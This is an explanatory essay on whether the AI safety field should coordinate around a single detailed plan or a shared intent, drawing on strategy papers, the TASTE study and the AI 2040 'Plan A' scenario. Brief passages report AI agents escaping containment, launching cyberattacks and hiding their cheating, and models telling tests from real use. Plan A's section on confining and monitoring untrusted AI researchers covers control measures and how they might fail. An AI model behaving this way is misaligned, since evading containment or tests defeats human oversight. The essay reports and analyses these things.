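# Should the AI safety field coordinate around one end-to-end plan or a shared intent?

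## What would it mean for AI safety to follow one plan or a shared intent?

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in the field disagree about how to coordinate this work. Some want an end-to-end plan that states who does what, when and why, and whose steps would together be enough to reach a safe outcome. Others want a shared intent, which sets a purpose, a desired end state and limits but lets each group choose its own means.

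*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from wide use of AI across society. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues) lists fewer and graver risks: takeover by AI systems whose aims diverge from what people intended, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands.

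The evidence also changes quickly. In February 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged, in a report he chaired, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By September he was telling the UN Security Council that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Those episodes fall short of a permanent loss of control, but they go well beyond what most readers of the February report would have expected to hear seven months later.

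### Who works on it, and who is in charge

Nobody can give orders to everyone in the AI safety field, which includes researchers at universities and nonprofits, safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes that test models, advocates, officials, and the funders who pay for much of the independent work.

Governments come closest to having the authority to impose one plan. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But a government's authority ends at its border, and each government uses it differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the European Union has one comprehensive AI law, China writes separate rules for particular uses,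 and South Korea's AI act took effect in January 2026. Its survey of 24 countries also found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, so many governments lack the systems they need to use the authority they have.

There are international forums and agreements on AI, but no international regulator. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Three months later, about 400 scientists were still calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

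Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly govern themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such risk management remains voluntary. Companies can therefore withdraw their commitments, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if danger approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

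The safety teams do not control their own employers either. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' consent.

Individuals choose where they work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. A month later, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio asked others to make a similar move. Even Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the field, could only ask people to move, because no one has the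 authority to reassign them.

### Plans, intents and theories of victory

"Plan" needs a strict meaning here because many documents called plans are lists of aims. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, judges whether a plan is sufficient by asking whether the world would end up in a good state if everyone carried out every action in it. A proposal that only made AI systems reliably obedient would fail this test, since a criminal or an authoritarian government could misuse them. BlueDot also wants a plan to cover every jurisdiction and the whole period until the world is safe, and to avoid relying on people to act strongly against their own interests. It wants people to take different actions that complement each other and serve one overall direction.

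A shared intent is much less detailed than an end-to-end plan. For example, its purpose might be to keep people in control of advanced AI, and its end state might be that every frontier developer uses safeguards that outsiders have checked. Its limits might bar groups from pursuing this by helping one company or state seize power, or by publishing details that make attacks easier. BlueDot would not count this as a plan, because its definition excludes sets of goals and high-level descriptions of a good outcome. But sharing an intent requires more than agreeing on a goal, because the limits forbid some actions that would serve the purpose. Groups that agree on the goal may find the limits much harder to accept.

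A theory of victory, a term from warfare, lies between a single plan and a shared intent. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, defines it for AI governance as an endgame combined with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is a state in which existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin on a similar scale) stays negligible, either indefinitely or long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. The strategy must be plausible and prescribe action, so hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI development does not qualify.

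Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate theories of victory. The first is an international moratorium on AI development beyond some threshold. The second is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that relies on AI, with the power to enforce safety on everyone else. The third is defensive acceleration, which means developing protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones. These are hard to combine. A strict moratorium could block the advanced systems that a defensive strategy depends on, and two groups that want the same end state could spend years undoing each other's work. Agreeing on an end state therefore doesn't settle how to reach it. A theory of victory outlines the route, and an end-to-end plan also assigns the tasks.

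Related ideas go by other names. Delaney and colleagues describe "strategic visions", which are high-level views about how to get through the transition to powerful AI. *The Missing Piece*, an essay on coordination, calls for a "grand strategy" to join technical, governance and policy work.

All of these have to cope with deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. AI safety faces all three problems. Researchers disagree about how safeguards work. For example, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned companies' reliance on monitoring what models do, arguing that detecting a danger does not prevent it. The pace of progress is also uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues considered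 it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. People also value outcomes differently. Someone who mainly fears AI takeover may welcome a single powerful enforcer that someone more worried about concentrated power will see as the catastrophe. More data might narrow the first two disagreements but would probably do little to settle the one over values.

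### Detail, authority and number

People who argue about "one plan" often have different questions in mind: how detailed the plan is, who could enforce it, or whether the field should pursue several plans at once. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two.

How detailed a plan is and whether anyone has to follow it are separate questions. *AI 2040: Plan A* lays out a detailed plan for the transition to advanced AI, but no one is required to follow it. Under mission command, a military practice, a superior gives a binding order about what to achieve and leaves the method to subordinates. So calling for a detailed plan doesn't necessarily mean calling for a central office, and a central office could set goals without giving detailed instructions.

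Central authority also doesn't determine how many approaches a field pursues. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had a single military head and paid for several competing methods of enriching uranium at once. A large funder of AI safety could also deliberately support rival research programmes. A field with no one in charge can still drift into a single approach because everyone reads the same papers and applies to the same funders.

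Plans can also be hard to count. Convergence Analysis suggests that a robust theory of victory would probably be a set of conditionals, with one endgame and strategy for one scenario and a different pair for another. That set could be called one plan with branches or several plans. For most purposes, the label matters less than whether anyone is working on the second branch before the first has failed.

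Keeping these questions apart makes it easier to see what an objection is about. Someone who dreads a committee with power over research is objecting to authority, and might not mind a voluntary roadmap. The worry that the whole field will bet on a mistaken idea is about how many ideas the field pursues, and a plan could address it by assigning people to alternatives.

### Four arrangements and one task

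The main positions in the debate can be placed on a scale, according to how much the groups settle together before they act.

| Arrangement | What the groups settle together | What each group decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Nothing | Its aims, methods and timing |
| Shared intent with limits | Purpose, end state, forbidden means | Which part of the problem to take on, and how |
| Agreed milestones with free means | Purpose, limits, and intermediate results with dates | How to reach each result |
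| One detailed plan | Tasks, owners, order and deadlines | Day-to-day execution |

The scale measures how detailed a proposal is. The number of plans and their authority can vary at any level of detail, and real proposals may fit partly in two rows. For example, the World Internet Conference defines "coordinated governance" as cooperation with clear divisions of responsibility and shared evidence about risks. This definition specifies more than a shared intent would, but it includes no dated milestones.

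Suppose researchers have shown that a new training method stops AI models from deceiving the people who supervise them, but it adds a few weeks and some cost to the training of each model. The task of getting every frontier developer to adopt it shows how following one plan differs in practice from following a shared intent.

Getting every developer to adopt a safety method would probably be difficult. In the Future of Life Institute's index of nine companies, overall grades range from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have published no safety framework, and the institute criticises them for leaving the gravest risks to government guidance. Executives at Mistral, the leading European company, play such risks down. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if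 well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Developers might well attach a similar condition to a safety method that slows them down. Even a method that passes every test today could fail unnoticed in a later model, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report.

Three people arrive at work on Monday morning: a researcher, the head of a policy group and a grant-maker at a foundation.

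With no coordination, each of them carries on with whatever seemed best on Friday. The researcher reads the new paper, finds it impressive and starts on a cleverer variant, or returns to an unrelated project. The policy group continues its campaign about chip exports. The grant-maker judges each of the week's applications on its merits. Two applications may propose repeating the same experiment, and there may be none about adoption in China. Developers who like the method will use it.

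Under a shared intent, all three have agreed that every frontier developer should end up using this method or an equally good one, and that nobody may pursue that goal by leaking company secrets or backing rules that only one company could satisfy. The researcher decides that the obstacle is probably the method's cost and sets out to halve it. The policy group considers legislation, an industry standard and private talks with company boards, and picks the one it does best. It turns down a tempting draft law because only the market leader could comply. The grant-maker looks for an obstacle that nobody has chosen to work on, which might be the lack of a version suited to Chinese developers' models. No one has assigned these jobs, so groups have to talk to each other to find out whether they have picked the same obstacle.

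Agreed milestones give the three of them dates to work toward. Suppose the groups agree that within three months two independent teams should reproduce the result, within six months an outside auditor should be able to tell whether a developer uses the method, within a year five of the nine companies should have adopted it, and within two years all nine should have. The researcher sees that no second team has yet reproduced the result and designs a replication, choosing the models and tests that seem most informative. The policy group works on the audit milestone, which requires access to the companies. It may seek that access through a statute, a procurement contract or an insurer's conditions. The grant-maker ties payments to the milestones and plans to ask what went wrong if the three-month date passes without the replications.

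Under one detailed plan, everyone works from a shared document that sets out tasks and deadlines. A researcher's laboratory, for example, has six weeks to test its method on a second developer's models and deliver the data, because the team writing the audit procedure starts in week seven. The policy group drafts the disclosure clause for lawmakers in Brussels, while a partner organisation handles Beijing. The grant-maker funds the two projects on this month's list. It refers any exciting application from outside the plan to the people who maintain the document, who decide whether to make room for it.

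What happens if the researcher refuses depends on who has authority, not on how detailed the plan is. If the plan is voluntary, the laboratory can decline, and somebody has to find a replacement before week seven. If the laboratory's only funder insists on the plan, declining may force it to close. The detailed plan can also include more than one method. It could name a second laboratory and give it a deadline to develop a rival technique, in case the first technique stops working on the next generation of models.

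## What do people in the field argue for and against a single plan?

People who want a single plan argue that anyone in the field could succeed completely at their own project and AI might still not be safe. If researchers found a way to control an AI system that was smarter than they were and hostile to them, someone would still have to get every developer to use it. A training method that reliably gave AI systems the right goals would meet the same obstacle, because companies might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars rebuilding their models. If the United States and China agreed to stop racing each other, someone would still have to check that they kept the agreement and stop other countries from taking their place.

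ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* applies this reasoning to METR and other organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. It points out that even if a test reveals a dangerous model, nothing forces the company to act on the result, and the hardest part won't get done if every group leaves it to somebody else.

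No single project could make AI safe on its own, so what matters is whether all the projects together would. Supporters of a single plan think they would not, because too few people work on getting developers to adopt safety methods and on enforcing their use. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with about 30 people in the field and a quick search of websites and forum posts. Companies are free to drop their safety pledges, which also suggests that enforcement is weak. But people may neglect enforcement because it is hard, not because they have failed to notice it, and a plan wouldn't make it easier.

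### What a visible plan would add

Some people think the field already coordinates well enough through published research agendas and conversations between leaders. Supporters of a single plan answer with a story about a carpenter who spends months making a beautiful door for a community centre, then delivers it and learns that the building is an open pavilion with no walls. Talking to other door-makers would not have helped, since none of them had seen the drawings either. If the field's leaders do have a complete plan in mind, supporters would like them to publish it, so that newcomers can use it and critics can improve it.

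A public plan could also guide funding. In a hypothetical example from supporters, a plan shows that 5 percent of the field works on enforcement when a third should, so funders could pay for more of that work and students would know what to learn. Supporters also expect a plan to reduce duplication. Some duplication is useful, because two teams need to run the same experiment before anyone can trust a surprising result, so a plan would mainly help by separating deliberate repeats from accidental ones.

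Supporters want a plan that fits in one sentence, with further layers of detail for anyone who wants them. Their first draft is to solve four problems (AI systems with the wrong goals, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and then enforce the solutions worldwide. They use "centralized" to mean that everyone can find the plan in one prominent place, and they don't propose an office that could make anyone follow it.

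They also propose a "king of the hill" rule for improving the plan, under which the current plan stands, however flawed, until someone produces a better one. Specialists would argue about each part on a public forum and vote on the alternatives. The top-level plan would change when a broad consensus favoured a replacement. Critics with no alternative could still add to a list of the plan's known problems, and a serious flaw that nobody could fix would then attract researchers and money.

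The rule addresses a real weakness, since criticising a plan is easier than writing one. On AI-Plans, a website where people post and rate AI safety plans, only one plan had a score above zero when one reader checked. But the rule favours whichever plan comes first. A critic may know that a step would do harm without knowing what to do instead. In that case the field should drop the step, even if that leaves the plan incomplete.

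### From a sentence to a plan

According to BlueDot's checklist, a plan should set out who does what, when and why. It should also survive the failure of some of its parts, and people should be able to tell early on whether it is working. BlueDot also expects a specific plan to leave out some of the people who now work on AI safety.

The supporters' draft passes BlueDot's test of sufficiency, since AI would presumably be safe if people solved all four problems and enforced the solutions everywhere. But it passes by restating the goal rather than explaining how to reach it.

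Filling in a plan's detail is difficult, as someone at BlueDot Impact found after spending more than 100 hours on AI safety strategy. They started from about five major risks and ended up with around 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions, many of which conflicted. For example, restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, makes it harder to spread control of AI widely. The results also tended towards muddling through by doing generally good things, with little guidance on what to do first.

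Working backwards from success went better. BlueDot Impact sketched five milestones:

- People know how to control advanced AI.
- Developers deploy only systems that they can control.
- Those who have such systems don't use them to dominate everyone else.
- Most people keep meaningful power as AI takes over their jobs.
- People use AI to tackle problems such as poverty and disease.

Different groups could each take charge of one milestone. However, the milestones had no fixed order, because a struggle over power might break out while developers were still negotiating over deployment. The exercise was most useful for finding things that would help with several milestones, such as buying time, training people and building relationships with politicians. Groups could pursue all of these sensible aims without a single plan.

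Convergence Analysis makes a related case for theories of victory, arguing that people find it easier to work towards one good outcome than to avoid many bad ones. It compares this to chess, where a beginner can learn one standard arrangement of pieces for the opening instead of memorising every trap. Stating the desired outcome might also reveal conflicts between groups. The chess comparison is weak because a player controls all their own pieces, whereas the AI safety field is made up of separate groups.

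The history of nuclear weapons, which Convergence Analysis uses as a case study, is also less encouraging than it might seem, because famous people proposed explicit theories of victory and governments adopted none of them. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force other countries to disarm. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and called for a world government. The physicist Niels Bohr sought cooperation with the Soviet Union, and interested President Roosevelt in the idea before a disastrous meeting with Churchill.

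People who agree on the need for a clear end state set very different standards for it. Convergence Analysis defines negligible existential risk as an expected time until catastrophe of several hundred or several thousand years. If the expected time is 1,000 years and the risk is constant, the chance of a catastrophe in any one century is 1 − e^(−100/1000), or nearly 10 percent. Supporters of a centralized plan have tentatively suggested a target of 1 in 14 million per century, borrowed from the odds of a fatal crash on a single flight. The two targets differ by a factor of more than a million, so a group aiming for the stricter one would still consider the risk an emergency after the other group had met its target.

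### Building blocks without a plan

Chris Leong's *Path to Victory* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Leong, who helped lead an AI safety fellowship in Sydney, doesn't expect any central authority to draw up a plan and hand out tasks, and thinks such an authority would probably make things worse. Even an agreed definition of the problem might do harm, because the field could ignore a threat or value that the definition left out. Agreement would also be hard to reach. At a retreat on a related topic, Leong and the other participants spent a lot of time trying to define their problem and failed.

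Under Leong's alternative, a few people take "heroic responsibility" for the whole problem. If nobody else is going to deal with some part of it, they make sure somebody does. Everyone else picks one thing they can do well and produces building blocks that others can use, such as information or resources. They review their choice from time to time, but not so often that they never finish anything.

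This arrangement depends on people knowing which parts of the problem still need work. The field could fail because nobody fills a vital gap, or because everyone wrongly believes that somebody has filled it. Leong therefore wants groups to admit even their possible weaknesses. For example, a training programme might warn that its selection process could rely too heavily on credentials. One difficulty, raised in a ChatGPT-generated critique that Leong appended to the essay, is that people benefit from appearing to have everything covered. Independent reviewers would probably find more gaps than groups would voluntarily admit, but someone would have to appoint and pay them.

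One reader complained that the essay offers advice on how to organise rather than a plan, and Leong accepted that "meta-plan" was a more precise word. Leong also had some sympathy for the criticism that the proposal would have been a solid plan for 2022. Building blocks can take years to find a use, and the field may no longer have that much time.

They also have to fit whatever other people eventually build. John Wentworth (2025), in *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*, illustrates this with seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps existed. While Alice works out the main route, the others try to help. One plans a stretch of road near the coast, and another finds a petrol station there. Alice then chooses Interstate 5, which runs far inland, so their work is useless. The friend who bought snacks has helped whatever the route, as has the friend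 who noticed that only two easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles and worked out how to reach the hotel from both.

Wentworth advises people who aren't tackling the central problem to choose work that would be useful under many solutions to it, because otherwise their contribution "will not be small; it will be completely worthless". The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that many fields, including medicine and mechanical engineering, advance mostly through small improvements that fit together easily. Greenblatt doubted that a change of paradigm would make current AI safety research obsolete before AI systems could take over the work. Wentworth thought such a change was certain to come before superintelligence, and that people needed to prepare for it themselves, or they wouldn't be able to tell whether the AI systems' research was any good.

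The advice also leaves room for preparing for a likely route. Another reader suggested that if Alice is 65 percent likely to take Interstate 5, a friend could reasonably prepare for that route, and Wentworth agreed. At those odds, preparing for Interstate 5 is better than general work if it would be at least about 1.5 times as useful when Alice takes that route (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5). Wentworth's advice applies most strongly when nobody knows the possible routes, and the two researchers disagree partly about whether AI safety is in that position.

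The story can support either side of the argument over a single plan. Announcing a route early would have saved most of her friends' work if Alice had chosen the right one, but might have wasted all of it except the work on snacks if she had chosen the wrong one. The friend who studied the mountain passes needed only a list of plausible routes, and people in a field could write such a list without choosing between them.

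### Walls and bridges

In *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, Jay Bailey (2026) uses the difference between walls and bridges to help explain why people in AI safety often talk past each other. Every brick improves a wall, whatever state the wall is in, but a bridge is useless until it reaches the other side, after which people can keep improving it.

Bailey has worked on standards for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models, and regards this as work on a wall. Bailey's reasoning is that a mature field needs good standards, so improving them should help even if nobody can explain exactly how they will prevent a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is instead trying to build a bridge. It openly asks for an international treaty because it believes anything weaker would fail. People with this outlook think the wall-builders' work achieves practically nothing,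 while the wall-builders think their critics are neglecting useful, unglamorous work in favor of a plan that is unlikely to succeed.

The same work can change from one kind to the other. Bailey gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Small improvements to today's tools might achieve almost nothing, but once the tools are good enough, each further improvement might make AI a little safer. Some walls also have to be complete to work. One reader gave the example of a velociraptor enclosure with a gap in its wall, where building the rest of the wall higher wouldn't keep the animals in.

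A shared plan is worth most when each group's work is useful only if others do their part, because nobody wants to start without knowing that the rest will get done. For example, some companies would accept a pause only if their rivals stopped at the same time. Making a safety method cheaper can help without a shared plan, since each saving might persuade another developer to adopt it. But it can be hard to tell in advance which kind of work a proposal involves. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, is a legally binding treaty, but it has turned out to be a useful part of a much larger effort, most of which does not depend on any one agreement.

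### Objections and replies

If the whole field follows one plan and that plan is wrong, the whole field fails. Supporters of a single plan accept this, and suggest that the plan should set aside resources for alternatives, with more going to backups for the parts most likely to fail. This would help with mistakes that people already suspect, but much less with a false assumption that nearly everyone shares, because the people who hold it would also be choosing the alternatives.

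Critics also worry that the field would settle on an approach too early and abandon some odd idea that would have worked. Supporters of a single plan reply that if people agree about this danger, the plan should be to try many approaches. For example, the field could explore freely for two years and then concentrate on whatever had produced the best results.

How well this reply defends the proposal depends on what the wide net leaves out, because BlueDot expects a real plan to exclude some current work. On its own, "cast a wide net" excludes nobody and gives nobody a reason to change what they do. A funder could turn it into a plan by naming ten approaches, dividing the money between them, and deciding in advance what results would end support for each one after two years. Some applicants would then get nothing, and outsiders could check whether the funder kept to the rules.

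That would be a worthwhile plan, but it would give up much of what supporters originally wanted, which was for people to find out when their work isn't needed. During two years of exploration, nobody knows what work will be needed, so a plan can at most limit how many people do the same kind. Supporters also answer the objection about a single point of failure by making room in the plan for alternatives. Each alternative makes the plan less likely to fail badly, but also makes it harder to tell anyone that their work doesn't fit.

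Publishing a plan might also help the people it is meant to stop. If governments revealed exactly how they intended to monitor AI chips, some developers could prepare to evade the monitoring. Supporters would publish the general approach and the jobs that need filling, but keep such details private. ControlAI puts more weight on openness, arguing that people can't coordinate around a hidden plan and that the public can't respond to a risk that insiders play down. Convergence Analysis is more cautious, and asks groups to make their theories of victory public "when appropriate".

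Keeping technical details secret is ordinary security practice and seems compatible with a public plan. Political plans are harder to make public, because the general approach of a lobbying campaign may be exactly what its opponents want to know, and officials may stop listening to a group whose long-term aims they reject.

Supporters of a single plan regard the difficulty of reaching and keeping a consensus as one of the most serious objections to it. They hope to make this manageable by dividing large disagreements into smaller questions and recording the reasons for each decision, so that newcomers can see what people have already argued about. This would help more with questions of fact than with differences over values, and people who lost a vote could ignore the result. Even those who accepted it might take a long time to act on it, since changing fields means learning new skills and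 finding new funding.

### Could the field pick the best plan?

The "king of the hill" rule only works if people can recognise a better plan. No study has tested this directly, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something similar. To test whether AI models could judge AI safety research proposals, the study first measured how far experienced researchers agreed with each other when judging the proposals.

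Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience to judge them. Each question went to four researchers, who scored its proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals at a time and checked whether researchers who had not discussed them with each other preferred the same one. Random choices would agree about half the time.

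The researchers agreed 53 percent of the time before the discussions and 49 percent afterwards. Agreement after discussion was higher, at 68 percent, for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, but these made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons. Discussion seems to have helped only the people who ended up confident.

Baig and colleagues also report a higher figure, 77 percent, for the 92 pairs of proposals in their final test for AI models. They chose pairs where the answer seemed clear because a researcher had judged both proposals with strong confidence after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The 77 percent comes from comparing that researcher's preference with scores from people outside the discussion, which was possible for 85 of the pairs. A more usual method, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gave 83 percent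 but covered only 50 pairs. The best AI model in the study, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, so asking a model to choose would not have settled the matter either.

People would give a plan for the whole field far more attention than the researchers in *TASTE* gave each proposal. One reader calculated in the discussion of *TASTE* that they had spent only about ten minutes on each, including the time for talking. More attention should remove some of the disagreement, since Baig and colleagues found that 17 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and another 9 percent because someone didn't know about earlier work.

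The two largest causes would be harder to remove. In 23 percent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they differed over how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. Both problems would probably be worse for strategies. The proposals were modelled on projects that one or two people could finish in four months, whereas a strategy depends on what governments, companies and future AI systems will do over many years. Judging a strategy also means deciding which catastrophes matter most.

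A vote can be useful even if individual voters often disagree. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers make mistakes independently, agreement of 53 percent would be consistent with each of them being right 62 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). A majority of 101 such voters would choose correctly about 99 percent of the time. But 53 percent is so close to chance that the researchers may have done no better than guessing. And people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences are likely to make the same mistakes, which a larger vote would not correct.

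The proposals in the study had also survived several rounds of filtering, so many of them may have been about equally good. A contest between plans would probably also leave voters with a close choice between a few, once they had rejected those that were clearly worse. No one would have the authority to make supporters of the losing plans give up.

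## What does a complete plan look like, and how well does it hold up?

The most detailed attempt so far at a complete plan is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and a small team of forecasters had already published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between AI companies ends, by default, in human extinction. Their new scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation in the form of a story. It runs year by year to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as inspections and economics. *AI 2040* forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes. In the story, the US and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

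Plan A rests on the unusual assumption that the United States will make only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart the Americans when that benefits it. Plan A therefore explores what a wise American government could achieve, but it doesn't predict that the government will be wise.

### Five steps

In the story, after a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s, the US government concludes that it has no control over events while it is racing China. In 2029 a new president offers China a joint system of regulation, and the training of new frontier models stops for about six months while the two governments work out the details. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, retells the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* and explains that China accepts because it shares the American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced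 tie would suit it. Both governments have to believe that the race itself endangers them. If only one did, it would give the other the lead by slowing down.

The second step is verification. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which few companies can design and few factories can make. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use a whole power station's output. The governments then move the chips to licensed sites that both sides can inspect. The plan estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first verification hardware at less than $10 billion. Without inspections, each government would have to assume the other was cheating, and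 the race would resume.

The deal also requires China to build its new data centres in Canada and the United States to build its own in Mongolia, where the rival power could quickly seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them, so neither would gain by leaving.

In the third step, which starts in 2030, companies resume training under a ceiling on how capable their models can be. National regulators enforce the ceiling, and both countries raise it at the same pace. Regulators steer companies towards using more computing power instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop ideas from spreading. The plan also calls for publishing almost all AI research as it happens, while keeping each model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) locked inside the data centres. Companies would have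 less reason to look for better methods, because they would have to share them with rivals at once. This step needs regulators who can recognise a dangerous technique and ban it in time. If they can't, AI systems could become more dangerous without any change in the number of chips inspectors count.

The fourth step is the safety research that the delay is meant to make possible. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause AI development once systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and set billions of copies to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. The companies keep these systems in sealed data centres with network links so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. This step assumes that people can confine AI systems they don't trust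 and still get honest research out of them. If the confinement fails, people could lose control years before the research is finished, and if the research is subtly wrong, they will go into the last step with false confidence.

That last step is the handover, which Plan A places around 2040. Governments give AI systems the final say over a few decisive powers, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep running day-to-day policy. This is safe only if the systems are aligned and people are right to think so. Nobody could count on reversing a mistake. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the plan for its authors, would prefer a much slower handover. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the authors would too.

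### Why ten years?

Alexander gives three main reasons for not taking longer. Agreements between rivals break down, as happened when New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. Hardware and algorithms improve, so training dangerous AI will eventually take far less equipment. And somebody may be using the 1.5 percent of chips that the inspectors never found.

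AI Futures Project's own figures allow a rough check on that last danger. Its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make the final run-up to superintelligence about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. At the start of 2029 in the group's story, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), and companies use around half of them for AI research. A government that hid 1.5 percent of the total would have 3 million, about one thirty-third of what the companies were using. At the central estimate, work that would have taken the companies one year would take the hidden project about 15 years (6^log₁₀33 ≈ 15).

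In the paper's racing scenario, the companies are about a year from superintelligence when the deal would have stopped them, so a 15-year delay would leave enough time. But at the pessimistic end of the range, the delay is only about seven years, so a hidden project that started in 2030 would finish in 2037, before the handover. Published research would speed the project up further, although chips wearing out would slow it down. The paper's example of a hidden Chinese project has only about 500,000 chips, which would make it far slower. The timetable therefore depends heavily on how many chips the inspectors miss and on a ratio that the paper says others should study.

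### Asking what happens next

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a method called scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If a government or company is passing up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why or change the story.

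For example, many people say the United States should beat China to human-level AI. Suppose it does, with a year's lead, and China responds with a national emergency programme to catch up. The Americans could spend the year sabotaging Chinese data centres, offer China a share of the technology, or do nothing and lose the lead. Anyone who recommends winning the race should be able to say which option they have in mind. The paper also considers laws that would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. If an American company doubts that it can trust its newest system, and a Chinese rival is two months behind, the threat of a lawsuit probably won't decide what the company does next. The paper accepts that such laws could still help with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI.

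The method exposed a gap in Plan A. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. When they wrote this down, they realised that a robust pause would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added an earlier crash programme to build it, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. The discovery also changed what they recommend doing now. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to develop, so a government that waited for a crisis before starting would have to delay the pause or begin it without being able to check whether the other side was complying.

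People can want Plan A's verification technology without supporting the plan. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a verification consortium of government and industry, prize competitions, and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. But it also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, which the country would give up under Plan A.

Proponents of scenario scrutiny acknowledge several drawbacks. A story can follow only one path, so it can't easily show that an event has a 38 percent chance of happening, or which details the argument depends on. Readers may then argue about the wrong details. Officials have little time to read long stories. Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. Proponents think the biggest risk is that people will fixate on one future, because people tend to judge events more likely when they can easily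 imagine them. To reduce this risk, the proponents suggest writing many scenarios with different starting points, which brings the method closer to scenario planning, where an organisation tests its strategies against several futures.

Passing the test doesn't show that a proposal is good. The authors compare the test to requiring a builder to submit a blueprint with a bid, which makes an unrealistic bid easier to spot but doesn't win the contract.

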